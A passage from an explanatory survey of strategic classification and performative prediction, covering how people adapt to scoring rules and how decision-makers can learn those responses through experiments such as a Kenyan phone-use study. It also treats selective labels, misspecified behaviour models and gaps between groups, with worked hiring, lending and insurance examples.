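| Mistakes about group D | None | Rejects qualified candidates who start between 0.3 and 0.348 |
| Cost to a group D candidate who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

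The subsidy narrows the difference between the groups' costs, which lets the college set a stricter threshold and cut its mistakes from 6.4% of all candidates to 2.4%. But the candidate in the last row has to raise her score much further, and pays about twice as much even with the subsidy. The subsidy leaves some candidates in both groups worse off and none better off. Hu and colleagues found similar results in other examples, including one in which the college considered rejecting a qualified candidate twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one.

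They suggest that a conscientious decision-maker could prevent this harm by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. If the college kept its threshold at 0.398, the candidate who starts at 0.35 would pay only 0.26. But unqualified members of group D who start between 0.232 and 0.3 could then afford to reach that threshold too. The college would make more mistakes than it did without a subsidy, so it would have no reason of its own to offer one.

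## How can a decision-maker learn how people will respond?

Records of a single policy lack facts about people that a decision-maker needs to choose the right weights, stakes or subsidies. If a company doesn't know how group D would respond to higher stakes, for example, it can offer higher stakes and count how many people qualify.

A decision-maker can learn how people respond by changing the rule as an experiment, because the rule affects what people do, and what they do may affect the outcome. Suppose the software company from the first example divides its applicants at random and awards one group one point per contribution and the other two. The first group averages 12 contributions and the second 14. Under the practice model, their average skills are 46 and 47, while under the signal model both averages are 45. The company can therefore tell the two models apart, which it couldn't do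 with any number of old records. The random division matters because if the company had instead raised the award from one year to the next, a stronger class of graduates could have produced the same difference.

### Testing one weight at a time

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, build algorithms on this idea. An agent in their model divides her effort among several actions, each of which may change several features. A matrix M records how much one unit of effort on each action changes each feature. If she chooses efforts a, her features go from x to x + Ma, and her outcome is

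Y = ω*·(x + Ma) + noise

where ω* holds the causal effect of each feature. The decision-maker sees only some of the features and publishes a set of weights, ω, on those. It knows neither M nor ω*. Effort costs the agent ½(a₁² + a₂² + …) points, so her best response is to put as many units of effort into each action as one unit of it earns in points.

Their example is a car insurer that knows whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs, by one unit each. Minivan drivers tend to be defensive drivers, perhaps because many are parents. A customer can buy a car, which adds two units of defensive driving because she wants to protect it. She can also learn to ride a motorcycle, which earns her a licence but removes two units of defensive driving because she becomes a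 thrill-seeker.

| The insurer gives one point for | What customers do | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a car | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | Nothing, as neither action affects this | 0 |
| Having a motorcycle licence | Learn to ride | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The insurer might want to make customers safer, predict accurately, or learn the true effect of each feature, and these aims conflict. Rewarding car ownership makes customers safer, although owning a car has no effect of its own. Owning a minivan helps the insurer predict, but buying one doesn't make anyone safer. Rewarding customers for having a licence increases accident costs, even though having a licence reduces them.

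To make customers safer, the insurer first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and measures average safety. It then rewards one feature at a time and measures the change, so three features require four rules. The best weights are proportional to the measured changes, which here are 2, 0 and −1. If the squared weights can sum to at most 1, the best rule with these proportions raises safety by about 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone. The insurer doesn't need to know why any reward works or how many hidden features there are.

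Accurate prediction is harder because the error has two parts, one from predicting outcomes in the original population and one from predicting how much adaptation changes them. In the signal world from the earlier comparison, the best predictor was 0.5x and extra contributions left skill unchanged. If only half of the applicants respond to the rule, that predictor overrates those who respond by 0.25, but subtracting 0.25 from every score would underrate everyone else. The most accurate rule awards about 0.45 points per unit and subtracts a constant smaller than 0.25. This rule is slightly less accurate on the original population but reduces the error that adaptation causes.

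A decision-maker could look for such a rule by publishing one, measuring its error, adjusting the weights and trying again. In general, this search can get stuck at a rule that is better than similar rules but far from the best. Shavit and colleagues prove that the search can be made to avoid this if the ordinary predictor overstates the benefits of adaptation, as it does in the signal world. The decision-maker can check for overstatement by comparing average predictions with average outcomes.

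Their method for finding the true effects requires the decision-maker to see every feature that affects the outcome. Ordinary regression is then right on average, but it may be very imprecise if some features rarely vary separately. The decision-maker therefore rewards each feature in turn to see how people's features change in response, then works out which rule would produce the most informative data, and finally runs the regression on data from people responding to that rule.

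Shavit and colleagues add that when every feature is visible, weighting each one by its true effect serves all three aims, but this is not quite right for improving outcomes under their own formula. If two features affect the outcome equally but people change one four times as much in response to the same reward, the best rule gives that feature four times the weight of the other.

These algorithms do not contradict Miller and colleagues' theorem, which concerns methods that receive only the original distribution and the agents' costs. The algorithms also receive the outcomes that follow each new rule. They still solve a causal problem, but with experimental data.

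### Using the rule as an instrument

A company may want to know how contributions affect skill even though it can't see everything that affects both. It can find out with an *instrumental variable*, which is something that shifts a suspected cause, has no other route to the outcome, and is unrelated to any hidden factor. Economists usually have to find one by luck, but *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) shows that a decision-maker can make one by varying its own rule.

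Suppose half of the company's applicants are enthusiasts, though it can't tell which. If contributions earned nothing, enthusiasts would make 14 and everyone else 6. Each contribution adds half a point of skill to a base of 46 for enthusiasts and 34 for the others. As before, an award of θ points per contribution leads everyone to make 2θ more. The company assigns awards of one or three points at random:

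| Award per contribution | Enthusiasts | Other applicants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 contributions, skill 54 | 8 contributions, skill 38 | 12 contributions, skill 46 |
| 3 points | 20 contributions, skill 56 | 12 contributions, skill 40 | 16 contributions, skill 48 |

In an ordinary regression on all these applicants, each contribution is associated with 1.7 more points of skill. This is over three times the true effect, because the estimate also includes the effect of enthusiasm.

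*Two-stage least squares* uses only the differences that the award creates. Raising the award by two points adds, on average, four contributions and two points of skill. Dividing the added skill by the added contributions gives 0.5 points of skill per contribution, which is the true effect. Enthusiasm doesn't bias the estimate because random assignment puts the same share of enthusiasts under each award. If contributions had no effect, average skill would be the same under both awards and the estimate would be zero.

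With several features, the company estimates a matrix Ω of how each weight in the rule affects each feature, and a vector λ of how each weight affects the outcome. The features' causal effects on the outcome are then Ω⁻¹λ. This calculation works only if the rules vary in as many independent ways as there are features, and if people can change each feature separately. To raise average outcomes, the company needs only λ, which is also what the insurer measures when it rewards one feature at a time.

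The method rests on three conditions:

- The rule changes the features.
- The rule affects the outcome only through the features the company records.
- The rule is independent of applicants' hidden characteristics.

Random assignment meets the last condition as long as applicants can't choose which award to apply under. If they could, enthusiasts would have more reason to pick the three-point award, since they have more contributions to be rewarded for. A company that has already changed its rule several times could use its records from before and after the changes instead of running an experiment, but only if it didn't make the changes in response to who was applying.

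The second condition fails for the car insurer. A reward for car ownership raises ownership by one unit and safety by two, so the method would estimate that each unit of car ownership adds two units of safety. But the whole gain comes from defensive driving, which the insurer doesn't record. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not a valid instrument in Shavit and colleagues' model. Their own model assumes that people cannot change the hidden factor. This assumption fits a student's family background better than a driver's habits.

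Harris and colleagues also assume that effects and rules are linear, that applicants know the rule fully, and that they respond rationally with quadratic costs. They tested the method on artificial applicants based on the records of 1,000 American students. The applicants came from advantaged or disadvantaged backgrounds, and the researchers set the effect of the SAT, a college admissions test, on college grades to zero. After 5,000 applicants, the ordinary regression estimate was still that 100 extra SAT points raised a student's grade average by about 0.05, while the instrumental estimate approached zero. Because the artificial applicants met every assumption, the results confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about real applicants.

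The estimate is more precise when the rules being compared differ more. In the hiring example, 450 applicants under each award give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.1. If the company preferred to use awards of 1.9 and 2.1 points, it would need 45,000 applicants under each for the same precision.

### When people change the outcome first

In Coate and Loury's labour market, workers decide whether to become qualified, and their test scores depend on that decision. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, show how a decision-maker can learn the distribution map in such cases. They assume that a rule affects people only through an action they choose from a short list, such as qualifying or not, so people who take the same action have the same distribution of features and outcomes under every rule. If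 the decision-maker knows these distributions from past data, it only has to learn how many people take each action under each rule.

People weigh benefits against costs as before, and costs vary randomly from person to person. A worker qualifies only if her cost is no higher than the benefit of qualifying under the rule, so the company learns one point on the distribution of costs from each rule it tries.

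Suppose the job is worth 10, and the company tries three thresholds that make qualifying worth 2, 4 and 6. It finds that 15%, 38% and 35% of workers qualify. A stronger incentive can't lead fewer people to qualify in this model, so the fall from 38% to 35% must be noise. Bracale and colleagues fit the curve that comes closest to the observed shares without ever falling. If the company tested each threshold on the same number of workers, the curve gives 36.5% at both 4 and 6. The company can then estimate the share for any incentive between 2 and 6, but it has little evidence outside that range.

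The random-cost model can describe people's behaviour even if nobody weighs costs and benefits. Bracale and colleagues prove that whenever more people take an action as its relative benefit rises, some distribution of random costs reproduces their behaviour exactly. The company's predictions can also be right even if it misjudges the value of the job. If it assumes the job is worth 10 when it is worth 20, its cost estimates will all be half the true figures, but its predictions for other thresholds will be the same.

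The company should run the most trials at incentives where about half of people qualify, because the results there are the noisiest. If F is the share who qualify at some incentive, the ideal number of trials at that incentive is proportional to the square root of F(1 − F). An incentive that leads 50% to qualify should therefore get five trials for every three at an incentive that leads 10% to qualify. Since the company doesn't know these shares in advance, it starts with evenly spaced incentives, estimates the curve and adjusts its plan. It repeats this in rounds, each twice as long as the one before.

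A company will also want to use what it has learned, so another version of the algorithm starts each round with trial rules and ends it with the rule that currently looks best. With the non-falling curve, the total loss compared with using the best rule from the start grows roughly as the number of deployments to the power of three-quarters. The company therefore needs sixteen times as many deployments to halve its average loss per deployment. That is feasible for a website that adjusts its rankings every hour, but not for an employer whose applicants need years to qualify.

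### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Unlike these three papers, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports how real people responded to a rule, in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to a rule.

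Every week, the app assigned each participant a "challenge" at random. In control weeks, participants earned nothing extra for their behaviour. Other challenges paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, and the researchers varied the amount at random. Participants had to opt in before they saw the week's challenge, so they couldn't join only when they liked the rule. They could still drop out later by not uploading their data.

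The researchers assumed quadratic costs, so someone whose cost parameter for a behaviour is c responds to a payment of β cents by doing it β/c more times. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, gives the estimates in US cents. The last column of the table is calculated from these estimates.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost parameter | Extra times a week if each pays one cent |
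|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

The order is plausible, since texts are cheap and receiving a call requires someone else's help. For behaviours that hardly responded, some cost estimates run into the billions, but these mean little more than that the experiment detected no response, because the method pushes the estimate towards infinity when the data are weak. People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. In the 2020 version, someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

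The researchers then used these costs to design rules that anticipate gaming. In the final phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. The app used either an ordinary rule or one that anticipated gaming, and either kept the formula secret or disclosed it along with an earnings calculator. Disclosure reduced predictive performance by an average of 23% under the ordinary rules and by about 8% under the rules that anticipated gaming.

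This is good evidence that decision-makers can measure how people respond and use what they learn. But the rules were not good at identifying high earners, as phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. In the terms of the instrumental method, the experiment estimated how rules change features but not how those changes affect outcomes, which a company also needs to know if it wants to improve people's outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues assume there is no such effect, which is reasonable because sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer.

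They also tested whether a company could learn the costs more cheaply through a survey of hypothetical questions. In the survey, making calls appeared only about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as sending texts, compared with 14 times in the experiment. Even so, in their model of behaviour, the survey-based costs achieved about four-fifths of the accuracy gain that the experimental costs did for a disclosed rule that predicts income. The survey gave no gain for a rule that predicts intelligence.

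### Learning about two groups

A company that wants to close a gap has to estimate each group's response separately. Suppose groups A and D are equally large. Raising the award from one point to three leads each member of group A to make four more contributions, each of which adds 0.5 points of skill. Each member of group D makes two more, each of which adds 0.2 points. On average, applicants make three more contributions and gain 1.2 points of skill, so an estimate that combines the groups is 0.4 points per contribution, which is too low for group A and too high for group D. A company relying on that estimate would also overlook that group A gains five times as much skill from the change as group D.

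If the company needs only equal averages, it can estimate λ for each group without separating effects from costs. In the linear models above, weights θ_g raise group g's average outcome by θ_g·λ_g, so the gap closes when

θ_D·λ_D − θ_A·λ_A = initial gap

An error in either estimate leaves a gap between the groups. In an earlier example, the company had to estimate the effect to within about 10% to bring the groups within two percentage points of each other. To estimate the effect of a contribution with a standard error of 10%, the company in the instrumental example would need about 1,800 applicants under each award, or 3,600 from each group. If group D makes up a tenth of applicants, the company would need 36,000 people to apply, and its experiment would have to include every applicant from group D but only one in nine from group A.

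Differences between groups can also be much harder to estimate than differences between behaviours. Björkegren and colleagues reanalysed their data using only one randomly chosen paid week per participant, since a lender might observe an applicant only once. Averaged over many such draws, the estimated costs of the various behaviours closely matched the full results. But the estimated difference between people with high and low technical skills varied so much from draw to draw that even its direction was uncertain.

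Harris and colleagues suggest that a company instead use what it learns to set each feature's weight equal to its causal effect. Two people who start with the same causal features, and can change them equally easily, then receive the same score, even if one of them is much better at changing features that have no causal effect. This is a form of fairness between individuals, but it doesn't close a gap between groups when one group starts behind and finds improvement harder, as the disadvantaged applicants in their simulation do.

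### Living under a trial rule

The insurer can discover that rewarding motorcycle licences makes drivers less safe only by rewarding them for a while, and some customers may have accidents as a result. Shavit and colleagues concede that their algorithms substantially reduce accuracy while the decision-maker is exploring, so some customers would be charged the wrong price. In the hiring example, a random draw could give one applicant 16 points and another 48 for the same 16 contributions. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may be "seen as unfair" and suggest keeping the variation within limits that are acceptable in the field. Smaller variation is easier to defend, but the decision-maker then needs data from many more people.

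The Kenyan participants had consented, could decline any week's challenge, and received at least a small payment whenever they took part. Ethics boards at two American universities and the Kenya Medical Research Institute approved the study. Job and loan applicants are in a weaker position, because refusing a trial rule may mean giving up the job or loan. The burden of testing also falls unevenly if a company needs equally precise estimates for a small disadvantaged group and a large advantaged one, as the one-in-nine figure shows.

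Time is another obstacle. Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods more for outcomes that follow decisions fairly quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, than for long-term professional success. If applicants need three years to respond fully, a company with ten features would need 33 years to try its eleven rules one after another. Trying them all at once on separate groups of applicants would take three years, but each group would be much smaller. The algorithms also assume that new people arrive in every round, whereas real borrowers come back and remember earlier rules.

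Björkegren and colleagues partly avoided the delay. They used focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, then discussed these with participants at the start to imitate what people would discover over a longer period. This works for gaming, but not for responses such as learning a trade, which an employer can't speed up.

### Outcomes for accepted people only

A bank sees who repays only among the people it lends to, and an employer sees on-the-job performance only among those it hires. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. It can bias even a well-designed experiment. Suppose the company in the instrumental example interviews only applicants with at least 12 contributions, and measures skill only among those it interviews. With an award of one point, only enthusiasts qualify for an interview, and their average skill is 54. With three points, everyone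 qualifies, and the average is 48. The company would conclude that the higher award lowers skill, although it made every applicant more skilled. Assigning the awards at random doesn't prevent this error, because the company measures the skill of a different group of people under each award.

Retraining can make a model worse even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example. In lending terms, everyone would repay, but only 10% of applicants have high incomes. The bank's model can give income a weight between zero and some maximum. The bank would choose zero if it could see every applicant's outcome. But with any positive weight, it lends only to people with high incomes, all of whom repay. Because the bank never sees that the people it rejected would also have repaid, retraining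 on its borrowers pushes the weight to its maximum.

A disadvantaged group usually has more of its members rejected, so the decision-maker learns least about the people whose outcomes it most wants to raise. The direct remedy is to accept some people at random, but this costs money in lending and may endanger others in bail decisions.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining instead. For each rejected person, the bank sets a range for the probability that she would have repaid, then guards against the worst case within that range. They prove a limit on how far one round of this can deviate from retraining with every outcome visible. The limit is proportional to the average width of the ranges, counting accepted people as zero. If the bank rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, this average is 0.4. If it can narrow each range to 20 percentage points,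 the average falls to 0.08. In a simulated lending market, the method did nearly as well as retraining with complete data. The procedure protects the accuracy of predictions but does not estimate how much anyone would improve under a different rule.

Bracale and colleagues show how to calculate the share of a group that is qualified without observing people's outcomes. Suppose the company knows from past data that 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants pass its test. If 44% of group D passes, then 40% of the group is qualified, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. The calculation uses test results, which the company has for everyone, including those it rejects. But like Penn and Patty's model, it assumes that nobody learns to pass the test without becoming qualified. If some people do, the company may wrongly conclude that it has closed a gap between groups.

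## What if the model of behaviour is wrong or incomplete?

A company can estimate the numbers in a model of behaviour by trying out different rules, but more data will not fix a model that has the wrong form. The company may be wrong about how people choose, what their actions cause, or what they know when they act. Some of these mistakes barely change the effect of a rule on average skill, while others can reverse it.

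### People miss the threshold

In the earlier example, the company invites everyone with at least 15 contributions. An invitation is worth two points and *a* extra contributions cost a²/4, so an applicant will make up to 2.83 more. If everyone chose her exact best response, all applicants who started between 12.17 and 15 would move to 15, leaving no one in between. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that the usual refinements don't remove this problem. Differences in costs affect who moves, but those who move still go to exactly 15. Even the slightly careless agents in Miller and colleagues' model never stop short of the threshold.

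Real data rarely show scores bunched just above a cutoff. In American credit scores from 2003, the distribution runs smoothly through 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, yet ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did pile up just above the pass marks, but only because teachers adjusted them while grading. The pile disappeared after grading reforms in 2012, although students still wanted to pass.

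A smooth distribution might also mean that hardly anyone responded, and lenders look at more than one score. The Kenyan field experiment is more direct evidence. Participants who saw the formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

Small departures from exact best response can have large effects on retraining. Suppose contributions are only a signal of skill, and applicants are more likely than not to be skilled if they started with at least 10. If everyone best-responds, a threshold of 12.83 is stable because everyone who started at 10 or above reaches it, leaving nobody between 10 and 12.83 to give the company a reason to change it.

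If 1% of applicants never adapt, some of them remain between 10 and 12.83. Most of those are skilled, so retraining lowers the threshold to 10. Applicants who started as low as 7.17 then move up to 10, and the company raises the threshold slightly to exclude them. They follow, and it raises the threshold again. In a population symmetric around 10, this continues until the threshold nears 11.4. About half of the people at the threshold are then skilled, and the company lowers it back to 10. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold is stable if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, never adapts. In their simulation, 1% was enough to cause large swings.

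The assumption of exact best response also makes a cautious company too strict. If the company sets its threshold at 12.83 to guard against gaming and nobody adapts, it rejects the 26% of applicants who have between 10 and 12.83 contributions (using the normal distribution from earlier). Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all models in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth and nobody loses from a lower threshold. Under mild assumptions, exact best response leads to the highest optimal threshold, and so the greatest burden on qualified people.

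They propose *noisy response* instead, in which each person best-responds to the threshold she perceives, which is the true one plus a random error. Suppose perceptions vary around 15 with a standard deviation of 1. An applicant with 13 contributions who thinks the threshold is 14.5 stops at 14.5 and misses the invitation. If she thinks it is 15.5, she does slightly more than she needs to. If she thinks it is 16, she stays at 13, because three more contributions would cost 2.25. These errors fill in the empty stretch and spread out the pile. Stable rules then exist even if some people never adapt, and the company's best threshold is lower.

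The company can estimate the size of the errors by asking people what they think the rule is, without trying any rules on them. But the guarantee for this procedure is weak. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the company's estimate is 1.2, the bound allows up to 66 percentage points more mistakes than the best threshold would make.

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that adaptation never changes the outcome. Under the practice model, applicants improve by about 0.15 points of skill on average, with or without noisy perceptions. With noise, more than half of the applicants who move stop short of 15 contributions, but they still learn from the ones they make. The noise mainly affects whom the company invites.

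### Is an exam score a causal feature?

Mistakes about causes are more serious. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) object to sorting features into causal and non-causal ones, because people usually change a recorded feature indirectly, through actions the decision-maker doesn't see. A student can raise an exam score by studying or by paying an impostor to sit the exam, so labelling the score causal or non-causal is little help in judging whether a higher score reflects more learning.

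This is a good objection to lists of causal features, but not to causal models. Xie and colleagues make their point with a causal graph, in which the recorded feature has one hidden cause that affects the outcome and another that doesn't. The coding test from earlier, which applicants could pass by practising or memorising, has the same structure. A company needs to know how people's actions affect the outcome, and labelling features as causal or non-causal is only a shorthand for that.

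In Xie and colleagues' own model, each unqualified person either cheats or tries to improve, in both cases by imitating qualified people. A cheat obtains the features of a qualified person without becoming qualified, and the decision-maker catches her with probability ε. Someone who tries to improve becomes qualified with probability q, and otherwise improves her features only a little. People don't know in advance what score they will get. Their costs vary but do not depend on how far their features move. For example, an impostor hired to take an exam may charge the same fee whatever the student would have scored.

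Suppose the exam passes 80% of qualified people and 40% of those who try to become qualified but don't succeed. Suppose also that trying to improve works half the time (q = 0.5) and the school catches 20% of cheaters (ε = 0.2). A student then has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of passing if she cheats and a 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% chance if she tries to improve. If both take the same effort, she cheats. If the school raises its detection rate to 30%, her chance of passing by cheating falls to 56% and she studies instead, although the exam and the pass mark are unchanged.

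Raising the threshold can make cheating more or less common. If q + ε is at least 1, a higher threshold always leads more people to cheat. If q + ε is below 1, cheating becomes more common at first and then less common, because neither action helps much at very high thresholds.

Xie and colleagues simulated lending with American credit-score data, setting q to 0.3 and ε to 0.5. When the lender ignored these responses, 33% of unqualified white borrowers and 51% of unqualified black borrowers cheated. Anticipating the responses and giving extra weight to successful improvement cut those shares to 14% and 16%, and narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 13.6 percentage points to 2.8. Random errors in q or ε weakened the benefits but did not remove them.

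Those figures describe decisions, and the groups' outcomes could remain far apart. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another start out qualified, and the groups cheat at the two lower rates. About a quarter of the unqualified people in each group then become qualified, which raises the qualified shares to 70% and 55%.

The parameter q is itself a causal effect. To estimate it, Xie and colleagues suggest auditing everybody, so that nobody cheats, and counting how many people become qualified. The model also leaves out people who give up, because in it every unqualified person either cheats or tries to improve. That is a serious omission for a company concerned about a group that the rule discourages.

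### When people change the outcome itself

Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, whose two-group results appear in a separate paper, study another alternative in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024). In this model, agents change only their outcomes, and their features change as a result. The main example is Coate and Loury's labour market. Another is a social media platform, where creators change what they produce, which changes the likes, views and comments they receive.

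As in the signal model, the outcome causes the features, but here applicants can add contributions only by first becoming more skilled, so rewarding contributions raises skill. Even if a company knows which variables cause which, it therefore also needs to know which ones people can change directly.

In this model, employers gain by anticipating how workers will respond. In the earlier example of two identical groups, 63% of a group qualifies if employers reject unclear test results, and 72% if they accept them. Either policy can persist if employers only react to the workers they see. If an employer gains 1 from each qualified hire and loses 3 from each unqualified one, rejecting unclear results earns 0.44 per applicant (0.7 × 0.63), while accepting them earns 0.55 (0.72 − 3 × 0.2 × 0.28). An employer who compared the two policies in advance would accept unclear results from both groups,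 and the gap would close.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the market, anticipating workers' responses raises both the employer's reward and the workforce's skill. In their simulation of a more elaborate labour market, anticipation reduced workers' total welfare and could still leave disparities between workers. Their model, like Coate and Loury's, excludes gaming.

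### People who do not know the rule

Even a company with the right causal model may misjudge what people know. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who are unsure how much weight the rule gives each feature, or how strongly one feature affects another. Their beliefs are normal distributions that may be centred on the wrong values. Each agent looks for the least effort that she believes will get her accepted with a chosen probability.

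Suppose an applicant needs ten more points. Each unit of memorising adds exactly one point. Each unit of practice adds one point on average, but she is unsure of the figure, with a standard deviation of 0.5. She wants to be 84% sure of success, so she plans for a result one standard deviation below average and counts each unit of practice as only half a point. She minimises the square root of the sum of her squared efforts, so she divides her effort between the two activities in proportion to the points she counts for a unit of each.

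| | Units of memorising | Units of practice | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the value of practice | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| She is unsure of it | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Uncertainty leads her to work harder overall but practise less. If only practice builds skill, she gains four points of skill instead of five. Two groups with identical costs could improve by different amounts because one knows more about the rule. Efthymiou and colleagues raise such differences between groups as a question for future work.

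They illustrate their model with heart disease. A doctor's risk score uses only conditions she can measure, such as high blood pressure, obesity and diabetes, but she would prefer patients to change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking. A patient who knows that the score depends only on blood pressure puts 0.86 units of effort into smoking less, 0.84 into diet, 0.82 into exercise and 0.62 into drinking less for each unit she puts into treating blood pressure directly. The score can therefore encourage healthier habits without measuring them. As patients become less sure of the score, they shift towards treating the conditions directly, because each habit affects several conditions whose weights they don't know.

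The numbers in this example are weak evidence about patients. They come from a survey of how strongly experts agreed that each link is causal, not how large its effect is. The model also assumes that people know which features affect which others, and are unsure only how strongly. If they are also unsure of the decision rule, their best choice becomes hard to compute, so it is less plausible that they find it.

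### Using only causal features

A company that doubts its model of behaviour might look for a rule that works under many models. Góis and colleagues show that a rule that uses only causal features can sometimes do this. Suppose a borrower repays if her income, in thousands, is at least 50, or at least 40 if she has family wealth that the bank doesn't observe. Incomes between 40 and 50 are *ambiguous*, because whether she repays depends on her family wealth. The bank requires an income of 50, and every borrower is willing to raise her income by up to 10 to get a loan.

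Everyone who starts at 40 or above then reaches 50 and repays, and everyone below 40 stays there and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes. If borrowers were willing to do more, it would still make none, because everyone who reaches 50 repays. But if they would raise their incomes by only 5, the bank would reject some people with incomes between 40 and 45 who would have repaid. If the bank also rewarded education, which doesn't affect repayment here, some people could qualify by taking a course and then default.

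Góis and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 4.6. They show that some causal rule makes no errors if people's willingness to adapt exceeds a finite level. The theorem assumes that each person's outcome is fully determined by their causal features and a hidden factor, and that anyone in the ambiguous region can reach a guaranteed good outcome through a change of limited size. In simulations, as people became more willing to adapt, the best linear rule gave less weight to a non-causal feature and eventually ignored it. When people adapted more than the institution had planned for, the causal rule stayed accurate, but a rule that used both features did not.

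The bank no longer has to know exactly how much people will change their features, but it still needs a lot of causal knowledge. It must know which features are causal, which direction of change helps, where the ambiguous region ends, and that people are able to make the effort needed to leave it. Góis and colleagues list two of these assumptions as limitations, that the region is bounded and that people can make the effort to leave it.

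A weaker result holds when outcomes remain partly random. A rule trained on old data has a bounded loss after people adapt if it uses only causal features, but its loss can be arbitrarily large if it also uses non-causal ones. This result assumes that the hidden factor doesn't affect the causal features. That is doubtful in the paper's loan example, where the hidden factor is socioeconomic status, which probably affects income.

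A rule that makes no errors can still leave outcomes unequal. If 20% of group A and 40% of group D start with incomes below 40, then 80% of group A and 60% of group D end up able to repay. Because prediction is perfect, error rates and predictive values are the same in both groups, but the base rates differ by 20 percentage points.

### Trusting the observed relation

Shrivastava and colleagues rely on the observed relation between features and outcomes instead of a list of causal features. They add a *single-index* assumption, which means that the chance of a good outcome depends only on one weighted sum of the features and never falls as that sum rises. This lets a company predict outcomes for people whose features move outside the range in its records. The assumption would fail in cases like Horowitz and Rosenfeld's spam dataset, where increasing a feature helped only up to a point.

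They also assume that the company knows the cost of raising each feature and that this cost is proportional to the increase, so everyone who responds changes the same feature. Suppose a rule awards two points per course and three per project, a course costs 1 and a project costs 2, and acceptance is worth 4. Courses earn more points for their cost, so people take up to four of them, and everyone who starts within eight points of the threshold reaches it exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues criticise this kind of exact best response, but it makes the learning problem manageable, because the amount of data the company needs grows only in proportion to the number of features.

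Shrivastava and colleagues compared several methods on public datasets. These are the results for one that concerns income:

| Method | People who changed features | People whose outcome improved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore adaptation | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Anticipate adaptation, but treat it all as gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Anticipate improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

The researchers simulated the outcomes after people adapted, so the results show how well the method works if its causal assumption is true, but they do not test that assumption.

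For a company that can't estimate how features relate to outcomes, they recommend the rule that would be best if all adaptation were gaming. They prove that, under their other assumptions, this rule makes no more errors than the best rule that ignores adaptation. This advice is about accuracy rather than improvement. In the table, the method that treats all adaptation as gaming makes half as many errors as the one that ignores adaptation, but it also leads to little more than half as many improvements.

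### When an approximate model is good enough

A model can have the wrong form and still be useful. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies a procedure in which the decision-maker tries a range of rules, fits a simple model of how the population responds, and chooses the rule that would be best if the model were true.

One of their examples is a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts. In lending terms, suppose a bank publishes a forecast θ of the chance that borrowers will repay, and a higher forecast gets them better terms. The true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², but the bank assumes it is a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. After many trials with forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bank estimates β as 0.275 and chooses a forecast of 0.81. The best forecast is 1, which has an average squared error of 0.200, but the bank's forecast comes close, with 0.205. If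 the bank had ignored the effect of its forecast and chosen 0.5, its error would have been 0.25.

Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra loss from this procedure is at most twice the sum of two errors. The statistical error comes from limited data and, for a broad class of models, shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The *misspecification error* comes from the model's form, so more data doesn't reduce it. If 5% of people behave unpredictably and the model is right about everyone else, misspecification adds at most 20 percentage points to the rate of mistakes.

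Methods that assume no model avoid this error but need more data. For a rule with ten adjustable weights, halving the guaranteed loss of one such method takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times for a fitted model. The plug-in procedure relies on the trial rules for its causal information, so selective labels can bias it too.

Small prediction errors can add up to a larger gap between groups. If a model predicts each group's average outcome to within two percentage points, a rule that it predicts will close the gap can leave a gap of up to four points if the errors run in opposite directions. More data from the same trials won't reduce the part of the error that comes from the model having the wrong form.

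### Misjudging one group's costs by 20%

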